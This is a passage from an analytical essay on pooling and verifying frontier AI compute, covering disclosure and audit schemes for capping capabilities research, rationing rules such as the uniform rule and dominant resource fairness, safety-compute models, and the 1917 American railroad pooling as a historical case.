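The conversion could also determine whether a company had broken a limit. If one company owned all 4,000 chips in the table and did its capabilities research only on the H100s, that research would take 19% of its compute by speed and 25% by power. The company would therefore comply with a 20% cap measured by speed but exceed one measured by power. So the coordinator has to set the ratios before anyone reports, and it should keep the original chip counts in case it needs to revise the ratios.

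### How a company would report its compute

Dean and Larsen's proposal for such a cap includes the most detailed reporting scheme so far, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. The scheme is meant to help companies trust each other. A company that slows its capabilities research takes a commercial risk, and its rivals have little reason to follow unless they believe it has really slowed down.

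The company first logs every workload in a database, recording the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For a research job, Dean and Larsen would add the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For inference, the log would record the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and whether the output was used for training. It would also include the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbade keeping it.

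Much of the data a coordinator would need probably exists already. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, frontier companies are likely to track compute meticulously to control costs and plan their infrastructure, and the main difficulty will probably be sorting its uses into categories.

Once the log is complete, the company converts the GPU-hours into a common unit and adds them up. A mixture of AI classifiers and human reviewers then separates capabilities work from everything else, and the company estimates how much compute was idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures for a company before and after it slows down:

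| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. The second row includes customer conversations if the company trains on them, or on paraphrases of them, because they then help improve the next model. Safeguard classifiers are models that watch for misuse. Research counts as non-capabilities research only if it has almost no effect on what models can do, so a safety project that also makes models more capable counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen divide the company's internal use of its models, for instance as coding agents, among the rows according to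 the purpose of the work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) admit in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundary is hard to define. They reject one perfectly clear definition, counting everything an AI company does, because it would give companies no reason to move compute to safety research or to customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute. This is a sensible rule for a cap, but it would make the published figures less useful for other purposes, since a company's "capabilities" share would include some work that did nothing for capabilities.

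The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that class had the wrong label, and readers could recognise a wrong label from a description, they would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one mislabelled project. If a fiftieth had the wrong label, the chance would be 45%, although later samples would soon raise it.

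Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under the California law SB 53, and later move to financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves, for fear of signing something untrue.

The last step is an outside audit. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that the auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims and that there isn't other compute it can't see. Ruling out hidden compute requires an inventory of chips as well as a log of their use. Lifland considers publication less essential than verification, so a coordinator could in principle receive the audited figures in confidence.

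Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is too open to misreporting to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead. The estimate is for a design, and they published it quickly and with little confidence in any one detail. If the 6% means percentage points of a company's total compute, the error would be small compared with a fall from 66% to 20%, so an auditor could still confirm a large slowdown. It would matter much more for enforcing an exact limit. Under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen also consider, a company that reported 15% might really be at 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

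### Three tasks, three sets of records

Checking a cap is only one of the things a coordinator might do. It might instead match idle chips with people who want them, or ration compute when there isn't enough. These tasks need rather different records:

| Data | Matching idle capacity | Rationing scarce capacity | Checking a cap on capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Those on offer | The whole fleet | The whole fleet |
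| Location | To choose a lawful, suitable site | The same | To inspect the site |
| Networking | To fit the job to the cluster | The same | To rule out large training runs |
| Ownership and leases | Right to lend | Right to redirect | Who must report the chips |
| Use and idle time | Hours on offer | The full schedule | Total hours in each period |
| Kind of work | The borrower's technical needs | Purpose and urgency of every job | Capabilities research or not |
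| Commitments | Those that affect the loan | All | Few |
| Planned additions | Few | All that arrive during the shortage | All, so that new chips enter the count |

Matching owners with borrowers is the coordinator's easiest task. The owner chooses which chips to offer and doesn't have to explain what the rest of its fleet is doing. If the offer is wrong, the borrower finds out as soon as its job fails to run, and the coordinator can stop listing that owner. The records have to be current, however, because chips that were idle last week may now be in use.

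Rationing also needs current records, and many more of them. A coordinator that takes capacity from one company and gives it to another must compare jobs that it didn't choose and may not understand. Its members also have an incentive to exaggerate how urgent their work is and to understate their spare capacity, and there may be no failed job to expose this. The coordinator therefore needs to verify both what members have and what they say they need.

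A coordinator enforcing a cap can use two-week-old figures to check whether a company stayed within its limit, and nobody has to decide which experiment should go first. But the records must be complete, because a cap on 95% of a company's compute leaves the other 5% unrestricted. By Epoch AI's estimate, 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 H100-equivalents.

A simpler rule would reduce the need for judgement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that during a temporary pause, companies could be required to spend all their compute on inference. An auditor would then need to confirm that the inference was for customers, but wouldn't have to sort research projects into good and bad. But the rule would also stop safety research that needs training runs.

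### Checking claims without revealing secrets

A company's logs reveal much of what its competitors most want to know, including its code, its training data and how much compute it is putting into a new idea. The traditional solution is to show them to an outsider who has to keep them confidential. Financial auditors already review confidential documents about data centres. Meta is building a large one in Louisiana through a venture with financial partners, and Meta's accounts depend on who has the power to direct that venture. Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, notes that the agreements that settle this are not public, but Meta's auditor, EY, reviewed them. An auditor could check a pool member's leases and job logs in the same way and pass on only the totals.

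When a developer rents its chips, the auditor can compare the developer's records with the cloud company's records of how many chips it supplied and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud companies should be legally required to help verify compliance with AI rules. But companies that own their chips, such as Google, would be reporting on themselves, as with the MAGIC proposal.

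Some of the information in the logs could be public. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies should publish most information about how far they have automated AI research and reserve the most sensitive parts for the government. They think leading companies in America and China probably already know the industry's general technical trends. But they would keep this disclosure voluntary, which might not be enough for a coordinator that has to rely on it.

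Companies or countries that don't trust any human auditor would need technical methods of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, an inspector checks that the models and outputs came from the stated process and have the required properties. For undeclared uses, the inspector checks that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has a hidden one. Only the check for hidden data centres requires a search beyond the company's own sites.

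The method for known data centres is compute accounting, which compares a data centre's capacity with the use its operator can prove. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove that 6.9 million of them went to inference, 300,000 remain unexplained. That is equivalent to about 417 chips running all month, which is enough for many small experiments but far too little for a frontier training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes security hardware that would issue a receipt for each job. Without revealing the models or data, the receipts could prove that no job contributed to a forbidden training run and that the jobs together accounted for the data centre's full capacity.

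In practice the account won't balance exactly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory and so do more arithmetic than the job needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a simpler check that avoids this problem. If slow connections separate a group of chips from the rest of the data centre, the group can't take part in a larger training run, whatever it is doing. An inspector could verify the connections without looking at any models. This would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but it wouldn't reveal much about small experiments, which also count as capabilities research.

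Other methods monitor the data centre from outside the chips. Training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that climate simulations and financial models can too. Software that measured network traffic and chip activity as well as power identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That would still mean misjudging about 500 jobs in 10,000, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against operators trying to fool it. Accuracy falls when a training run is spread across several providers, as it might be in a pool.

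Cryptography could offer the strongest protection. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to show that a particular model produced an answer, while keeping both the model and the customer's question secret. Researchers have demonstrated this for small models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that for frontier models the extra computing time is still orders of magnitude too great for commercial use, and that none of the four vendors it examined sells such a system. Proofs about training are not ready for use either. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* lists thirteen open problems to solve before anyone could use its method in the field.

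Proofs that need less computation require trade-offs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks selected parts of the calculation instead of proving all of it, which makes the proofs much faster to produce. Its formal guarantee covers a company secretly substituting a different model, but doesn't yet cover every way of forging an answer. The checks can also expose some of the model's internal values, which a company might consider a trade secret.

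Opinions differ on how close verification is to practical use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify immediately or in the near future. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because they consider governments determined to cheat, which they expect could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Protection for whistleblowers and interviews with staff need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are developing pilots. One of the more complete designs for existing data centres, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is still a working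 draft, and its author is asking experts to find mistakes in it.

A pool of American companies would probably need less than two rival governments would, since it could use ordinary auditors and courts. For matching idle chips, it would hardly need the new technology at all. A cap on capabilities research is harder to verify, even with perfect cryptography. A proof can establish which program ran on which data, but someone still has to decide whether the program was capabilities research, which may require reading code the company wanted to keep secret.

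## How could pooled compute be divided, and what authority does each method need?

With good records, a coordinator knows how much compute a pool has, but it still needs a rule for dividing it. It could go by what each member contributed, what each will pay, how reviewers rate each project, or how much each member says it needs. It could also let companies keep their own chips and set minimum or maximum shares for kinds of work, such as safety research. These methods require very different amounts of information and authority:

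| Method | What the coordinator must know | What it must be able to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to contribution | What each member put in and has used, in a common unit | Members to stop when their time runs out |
| Prices or auctions | The bids and the capacity on sale | Payment by buyers, delivery by owners |
| Review of proposals | What each project is for and what it needs | Delivery of the hours that owners promised |
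| Rationing by stated need | Each member's claim, and who owns that member | Owners to release chips, members to accept less than they want |
| Fixed shares for kinds of work | Each company's total compute and the purpose of every job | Companies to move their own compute from one use to another |

### Contributions, prices and proposals

A coordinator needs little authority to divide compute by contribution. Under Gajewski and Conrad's plan for startups to share a cluster, for example, the coordinator would only have needed a meter, control of the queue and, if members had brought different chips, an agreed conversion ratio. No startup would have had to explain what its jobs were for. The drawback is that a lab that contributes a tenth of the chips can count on only a tenth of the computing time, however urgent its work is.

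An auction can move compute to more valuable work without the coordinator having to judge what is valuable. But a bid also reflects the bidder's wealth, so a university testing a safety method could lose to a company making advertisements. A rich developer might also buy compute just to keep it from a rival, and the coordinator would need the power to limit purchases to prevent this.

Governments can also use prices to hold down total compute use. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator fixes the total amount of an activity and companies trade allowances within it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) applies the idea to AI to reward efficiency. With a tax, the regulator sets the price and lets the total vary. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would put a hard cap on a company's research compute and a progressive tax on its use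 below the cap. Under either method, the regulator has to meter compute use by companies that would rather not take part, so it needs legal powers that someone auctioning donated chips does not.

A coordinator can have experts review and compare proposed projects, as the NAIRR pilot does for researchers. This lets the coordinator favour important work by people who have no money or chips. Review would be awkward among frontier developers, because the people who best understand one company's experiments mostly work for its competitors. It is also slow, so it suits projects planned months ahead better than a sudden rise in customer demand.

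### Rationing by stated need

Suppose a pool has 120 units of compute and three labs need 20, 50 and 80, which adds up to 150. Under proportional rationing, every lab gets the same fraction of its claim, in this case 80%, so the labs receive 16, 40 and 64 units.

Suppose the third lab claims 160 instead of 80. The claims add up to 230, so that lab gets 160/230 of the pool, or about 83 units, which is more than it needs. The other two drop to about 10 and 26, but they can defend themselves by exaggerating too. If all three labs claim twice what they need, they again get 16, 40 and 64, but the pool appears to be short by 180 units when it is really short by 30. A coordinator that bought new chips on this evidence would buy far too many.

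*Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) studies this problem in supply chains, where one supplier with limited capacity sells to several retailers and only the retailers know how much they need. It shows that under a broad class of rationing rules, retailers order more than they need. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) finds that proportional rationing may have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever the retailers order, at least one would do better by changing its order. A retailer can then justify ordering any amount above its real need.

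The uniform rule removes this incentive. Each lab gets its full claim up to a common ceiling, and the coordinator sets the ceiling so that the shares add up to the capacity. If the claims are c₁, c₂ and c₃, the ceiling λ solves

min(c₁, λ) + min(c₂, λ) + min(c₃, λ) = 120

With honest claims, λ is 50 and the labs get 20, 50 and 50. If the third lab claims 160, it still gets 50. The first lab could get 40 by claiming 40, but it only needs 20, so it would gain nothing, and each of the other labs would get 10 fewer units.

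*The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) proved that the uniform rule is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. Efficient here means that nobody gets more than they want when demand exceeds supply. Anonymous means that shares depend on the claims, not on who makes them. Strategy-proof means that nobody can do better by misstating what they want, whatever the others do.

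The proof assumes that each claimant has an ideal amount and is worse off the further it gets from that amount in either direction. That is reasonable for a lab with one job to run, but much less so for a frontier developer with a long queue of experiments, which could use almost any amount of compute. If all three labs want everything they can get, the ceiling falls to 40 and the uniform rule becomes an equal split. The rule also doesn't account for the value of the work, so the third lab is 30 units short whether it would have used them to test a safety fix or make cartoons.

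If claimants are anonymous, a lab can also gain by splitting itself in two. If the third lab registers a subsidiary and the two each claim 40, the ceiling falls to about 33 and together they get 67 units instead of 50. The coordinator therefore has to know who owns each claimant, even though it doesn't have to check their claims.

A coordinator that cares about the value of the work could serve the labs in a fixed order. If it served the third lab first, that lab would get 80, the second lab 40 and the first lab nothing. Sprumont mentions that this kind of queue also gives people no reason to lie about amounts, although it isn't anonymous. But if applicants can influence their place in the queue, they will exaggerate the importance of their work, as applicants did with wartime priorities.

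Members can also manipulate allocations based on past use, even though past use looks more objective. Carmakers often allot scarce models to dealers according to past sales. In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, Lariviere and Cachon showed that this leads retailers to increase their sales to protect their future allocations. Compute use is even easier to inflate, because a program can occupy a chip without doing useful work. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy for a set share of the time, such as 80%, and some users ran empty loops to reach the target.

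However, Cachon and Lariviere proved that no rule that makes retailers order honestly also maximises their total profit, and that switching to a rule that ensures honest orders can leave everyone with lower profits. A coordinator might therefore reasonably accept some exaggeration if the resulting shares are better. It would then need other evidence, such as job logs, before using the claims to plan new capacity.

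### Chips, memory and power together

The uniform rule divides one resource, but AI jobs need several. A training run may use most of a site's power, while a service that stores long conversations may run out of memory first. If the coordinator rationed only chips, a lab could take nearly all the memory while using a modest share of the chips.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), the source of the empty-loops example, proposes a solution to this kind of gaming. A member's dominant resource is the one for which its share of the pool's supply is largest. The coordinator tries to equalize these largest shares across members. Whenever there is room for another job, the scheduler starts one for the member whose largest share is currently the smallest.

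Take an invented pool with two labs. Lab A's jobs need a lot of memory, and lab B's need a lot of power:

| | Chips | Memory (terabytes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 400 | 1,200 |
| One job for lab A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One job for lab B | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Lab A's share, 300 jobs | 300 (30%) | 300 (75%) | 300 (25%) |
| Lab B's share, 300 jobs | 600 (60%) | 60 (15%) | 900 (75%) |

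Each lab gets 75% of the resource it uses most heavily, and together the labs use all the power. If the coordinator had given each lab half of each resource, each could have run only 200 jobs.

Lying doesn't help here either. If lab B claims that each job needs 4 kilowatts, it reaches its limit sooner and gets chips for only 225 jobs. Ghodsi and colleagues show that lying can help in a market where every user starts with an equal share of each resource and then trades. In their example, one user raises her share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming that each task needs twice as much memory as it does.

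Under dominant resource fairness, adding resources to a pool can reduce the number of jobs a member can run. Suppose the pool in the table gets another 300 kilowatts. Each of lab B's jobs then takes a smaller fraction of the power, so lab B is entitled to run more of them, and the extra jobs take chips from lab A. Lab A drops from 300 jobs to about 286, although the pool has more power and no less of anything else. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no method can always avoid this while also using resources efficiently and guaranteeing each of n members at least 1/n of some resource. A coordinator would have to warn members about this before they joined.

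The method also assumes that jobs need resources in fixed proportions, but developers can sometimes save memory by repeating calculations. Like the uniform rule, it treats every job as equally valuable.

### Minimum and maximum shares for kinds of work

A coordinator concerned mainly with how companies use their compute can regulate that use directly. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would wait until automated AI research crossed a risk threshold and then give companies incentives to move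 resources elsewhere.

Setting a separate compute limit for each category of work gives companies a reason to mislabel their work. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cloud provider that set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" tasks. Some users found the map quota too small, so they ran map tasks in slots meant for reduce tasks.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capabilities work as safety research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors, so an auditor could mainly check that the work was public. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to protect them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a low minimum share for safety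 research, perhaps 5%, and raise it if the research proved useful.

Customer work creates another loophole, because a developer could sell computing time to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It also proposes giving auditors about as much access as privileged employees have.

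Fixed percentages also become less restrictive as fleets grow. If a company's compute doubles every six months, then after about 20 months, 5% of its compute will equal half of what it started with. The coordinator would therefore need the authority to change the shares as well as set them.

### Should customers or research pay for safety?

Extra compute for safety has to come from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one lab that could take it from customers or from capabilities research. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

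The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, x is the share used for capabilities research, and φ(F) is the research speedup from better models. Gan sets ε at ½, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. At the starting shares, the period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share extends it to only just over 22 months, because the lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

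The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophic loss of control over AI occurs, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F, k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Taking compute from customers increases S without changing when new models arrive. Taking it from research also delays new models, which gives S more time to grow, but the lab spends longer at each dangerous level and customers wait longer for better models.

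Gan asks how a regulator could minimise the risk without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff period (about two months' worth) or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year. Safety compute can come from research or from customers. At the allocation where Gan compares these sources, a unit taken from research reduces total hazard 25% more than a unit taken from customers. Whether this justifies the delay to progress depends on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff period. If customers can immediately use them all, their share of compute rises to 95%, so they lose a lot from delay and the safety compute should come from their share. If customers can't use any of them, their share stays at 45%, so they lose less from delay and some safety compute should come from research too. The break-even point is a customer share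 of 63.5%.

If customers pay and safety research gets a constant 14.8% of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the lab does most of the safety research early, the probability falls to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all the later danger. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, the early plan lowers it to 14%.

These figures can't show how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works. The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumed that safety research works, setting its productivity so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%. Gan also assumed that the danger ends with the takeoff period. When Gan tested a fixed plan with the same budget and let the danger continue past that period, the probability of catastrophe was above 99%.

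Even who should pay depends on which plausible values are used. If a lab puts more than 64% of its compute into research, research should pay regardless of what happens to the chips later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests research should pay, but the 73% also includes free users and internal work. The answer also depends on how quickly customers' benefit from additional compute declines, which Gan assumed rather than measured.

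The model covers only one lab and assumes that its rivals don't react and that a regulator can see and enforce every share. It may help a coordinator choose between two sources of compute, but it can't show whether companies would obey.

### Why would a member stay?

In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three rival labs that each gain from being first but bear only part of the risk they create. The takeoff period lasts 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, so the 69 months is an illustration, not a forecast. But the incentive problem is realistic, since a lab may do best when only the others obey the rule.

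Promises don't change this incentive much. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that, in the model, the accord would not slow the race.

A penalty deters cheating if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If a lab could make $1 billion by secretly breaking the rules and has a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $4 billion. With better records, the coordinator would catch more cheats and could set smaller penalties. A lab that leaves openly is easy to catch, but the coordinator can punish it only if a contract or law still binds it. Members could pay deposits in advance, which the coordinator would keep if they left early. Gajewski and Conrad asked startups only for a month or two's notice, enough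 time to find a replacement, but a pool of four frontier developers would have few replacements to choose from.

A coordinator can also encourage labs to stay by withholding the pool's benefits from those that leave. How well this works depends on how it divides the compute. If each lab in the earlier example contributed 40 of the pool's 120 units, the uniform rule would give them 20, 50 and 50. The first would still have all it needs, and the other two would have more than they would alone. But if the third lab contributed 80 units and the others 20 each, the third would get back only 50 and would be better off leaving. The coordinator could prevent this by guaranteeing members the use of what they contributed and sharing only what they leave idle. There would be nothing to share that week, however, because every lab needs at least as much as it contributed.

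Members of a pool can become more tempted to leave over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause AI development while their compute continues to grow. As it grows, a cheat could get ahead faster, so each country needs to spend more on monitoring the other. In the paper's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring cost for about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These numbers depend on assumed national payoffs, but a pool that limited its members' research would face the same problem as their compute grew.

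Belfield would use control of future chips to hold back rivals, but a coordinator could also use it to keep members in a pool. If members' compute doubles every six months and a lab that leaves gets no new chips, after a year the lab will have a quarter as much compute as a comparable member. The coordinator would need influence over chipmakers and a way to stop the lab from renting chips or buying them second-hand. The United Nations brief on verification points out that some countries' export controls already make this kind of power contentious.

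Withholding chips may not work in time, though. In Gan's takeoff model, half of the rise in capability happens in the last three months of an 18-month period. A lab that left the pool at the start of those three months could finish with the chips it already had. To stop it, the coordinator would need power over those chips, either through the cloud companies that host them or through a court.

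## What happened when rival American railroads pooled without legal power in 1917?

In April 1917, competing American railroads agreed to run their lines as one system for the rest of the First World War. The board that coordinated them relied on the railroads' promises and had no legal power over them. It had some success in moving empty freight cars to where shippers needed them, but by the end of the year freight had jammed the eastern lines and the federal government had taken control. The case is only partial evidence that a pool of competitors needs a coordinator with legal authority, because the railroads had several other problems, some of which came from officials who did have authority.

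### The railroads' promise

The United States entered the war on April 6. Five days later, nearly 700 railroad executives signed a resolution in Washington at the request of the Council of National Defense, a committee of six cabinet members. According to Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, they promised to form a continental system, "merging during such period all their merely individual and competitive activities". They also agreed to set up an organisation to decide operating policy, and to carry out its decisions.

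That organisation was the five-member Railroads' War Board. Fairfax Harrison of the Southern Railway chaired it, and the other members came from the Pennsylvania, the New Haven, the Southern Pacific and the Burlington. All five held senior posts at companies that could gain or lose traffic through the Board's decisions. Daniel Willard, president of the Baltimore and Ohio, kept the Board in touch with the Council, and Edgar Clark kept it in touch with the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads.

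Subcommittees reported to the Board on car service, equipment, supplies, tariffs and accounting. The car service group, which managed the movement of freight cars between companies, was older than the Board. The railroads had stationed it in Washington during a traffic jam in 1916 and strengthened it that December. Dixon thinks they did so to head off the ICC, which was asking Congress for power over cars.

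### Moving empty cars

Railroads had been sending freight cars over one another's tracks since the 1860s to avoid reloading goods at each company's border. The borrower paid the owner a daily charge, but cars still piled up in some places and ran short in others. The Board therefore ordered railroads with spare empty cars to send them to railroads that needed them, regardless of who owned the cars. Lee (1918) reports in *Combination, Not Competition, of Railroads* that one order required 36 railroads to send 68,815 cars to 54 others. That equaled nearly half of the national car shortage on May 1.

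To give such an order, the Board had to know roughly which railroads had too many cars and which had too few. Dixon does not describe the returns they sent in. The usual measure of need, the car shortage, was a count of shippers' orders that railroads couldn't fill. Lee, who argued the railroads' side, conceded that shippers often ordered more cars than they could use, or ordered the same cars from several railroads at once. Cachon and Lariviere's theory predicts such inflated orders when buyers compete for limited supply.

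The Board also saved cars by pooling their contents. Coal normally waited at a port for the ship its owner had hired. Once shippers pooled their coal, a ship could load whatever coal was at the front of the line. Lee cites an estimate that this saved 133,000 cars at four Atlantic ports. The Northern Advocate (1917), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that pooling coal and ore on the Great Lakes saved another 52,000. In September, the Board let any railroad reload an empty box car for any destination, regardless of who owned the car. It also urged shippers to load cars to 10% above their marked capacity, and it cut passenger trains to free locomotives and track.

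At first, the results looked excellent. In May 1917 the railroads carried over 16% more freight than in May 1916, with only 1.6% more cars and 0.5% more locomotives. The Board was only a few weeks old, however, so it can hardly deserve most of the credit. The figures for the rest of the year come from Lee and from the magazine Financial History (2024):

| Date in 1917 | Car shortage | Loaded cars stuck in the East |
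|---|---|---|
| February | 145,000 | over 145,000 |
| May 1 | 148,627 | |
| July | 105,782 | 60,000 |
| August 1 | 33,776 | |
| Early November | over 148,000 | over 180,000 |

The November shortage is suspiciously close to Lee's figure for May 1, and one of the two may be a copying error. But the number of loaded cars in the East had tripled since July, so the summer's improvement had almost certainly gone. Some of that improvement was probably seasonal. Dixon points out that freight cars also covered more miles per day in the spring and summer of the next two years.

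### What the Board could not order

Section 5 of the Interstate Commerce Act barred railroads from pooling freight or earnings. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, banned agreements that restrained trade, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1897 and 1898 that it applied to railroads. Shippers also had a legal right to choose the route their goods took.

If the Board moved a trainload of steel from a crowded line to a quiet one, the crowded railroad would lose the revenue, and the law prevented the quiet railroad from sharing it. If the shipper had asked for the crowded line, the railroads could also be liable for ignoring the request. Moving an empty car cost its owner much less, because the owner kept its customers and would eventually get the car back.

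The Board asked the attorney general, Thomas Gregory, to promise not to prosecute railroads for pooling. He refused, according to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a 2017 history by Rudolph Daniels. The Justice Department also inquired into the railroads' agreements during 1917, so one part of the government was investigating cooperation that another part had requested. AI developers would also have to consider this risk under modern antitrust law.

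Congress created new powers over freight that year but gave them to the ICC and the president, not the railroads' committee. The car service law of May 29 let the ICC make rules for the movement, exchange and return of cars, and change them without notice in an emergency. The ICC chose to hold this power in reserve and work with the committee. A law of August 10 let the president give priority to freight essential to national defence, and protected railroads that obeyed his orders from penalties under other laws.

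The *Memorandum Concerning Section 6. Interstate Commerce Commission*, in President Woodrow Wilson's papers, proposed using presidential authority to make the railroads' own executive committee a Transportation Priority Board. The board's orders would have needed approval from the Council of National Defense or its advisers. This would have given the existing coordinator some legal power without nationalising the railroads. Wilson instead gave the job of setting priorities to Robert Lovett, a Union Pacific executive, who had issued only two orders by mid-November.

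### The autumn jam

The railroads obeyed many of the Board's orders, but each kept as much of its own business as it could. Executives still dealt with their own customers, and some put their company's interests ahead of the agreement. On November 24, the Board ordered the eastern railroads to pool their tracks, terminals, cars and locomotives and to operate as a unit. The Board called these measures revolutionary, and Dixon found it "amazing" that it had waited so long to take them. According to Lee, the combined system had 65,000 miles of track, 1,194,000 cars and 677,000 employees. A committee of local executives began to turn away freight, divert trains and suspend passenger services.

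The Board issued this order even though it went well beyond what the pooling ban allowed, so fear of prosecution can't fully explain the delay. Dixon suspects that the Board moved only as fast as its members would support, a limit that would have been a problem even if pooling had been legal.

Government departments made the jam worse with priority tags, labels marking cars to be moved ahead of others. Similar placards had worked well in 1916, when the army sent troops and supplies to the Mexican border. But in 1917 almost any official could use the tags, and no one compared one department's needs with another's. Dixon reports that at times more than 80% of the freight on the rails had priority, and Railway Age reports up to 85% in some regions.

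With so many tags, priority loses most of its value. Suppose 1,000 cars are waiting in a yard that can send out 100 a day. If 100 cars have tags, they can all leave on the first day. If 800 have tags, the last of them leaves on the eighth day, and crews can't tell from the tags which of the 800 are urgent. Crews also have to pull tagged cars out from among the others, which takes time and track space that a crowded yard doesn't have.

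The people behind the tags had plenty of authority but allocated badly. Lovett's formal orders also had unwelcome effects. In August he gave top priority to coal bound for the Great Lakes, so trains full of coal passed through Ohio towns that were running out of it. Some residents tore up tracks to stop them, according to *The Wilsonians As War Managers* (Johnson, 1977). On December 8 another order put many goods ahead of coal, just before the coldest weather in decades.

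### The federal takeover

On December 1 the ICC told Congress that the railroads needed unified operation and offered two ways to get it. The government could run them, or it could suspend the antitrust laws and the pooling ban so that the companies could run them as one system. One commissioner, McChord, dissented and wanted the president to take over at once. Wilson did so on December 26, under a power Congress had given him in August 1916. According to Railway Age's summary of Daniels's history, the War Board and railroad managers had themselves asked for federal operation.

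In his public statement, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, Wilson (1917) praised the Board's members but said they lacked the authority to "re-arrange charges" or compensate companies for lost earnings. Some railroads had already lost money by following the Board's orders. Wilson put the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of a new Railroad Administration, whose orders overrode those of state and federal regulators.

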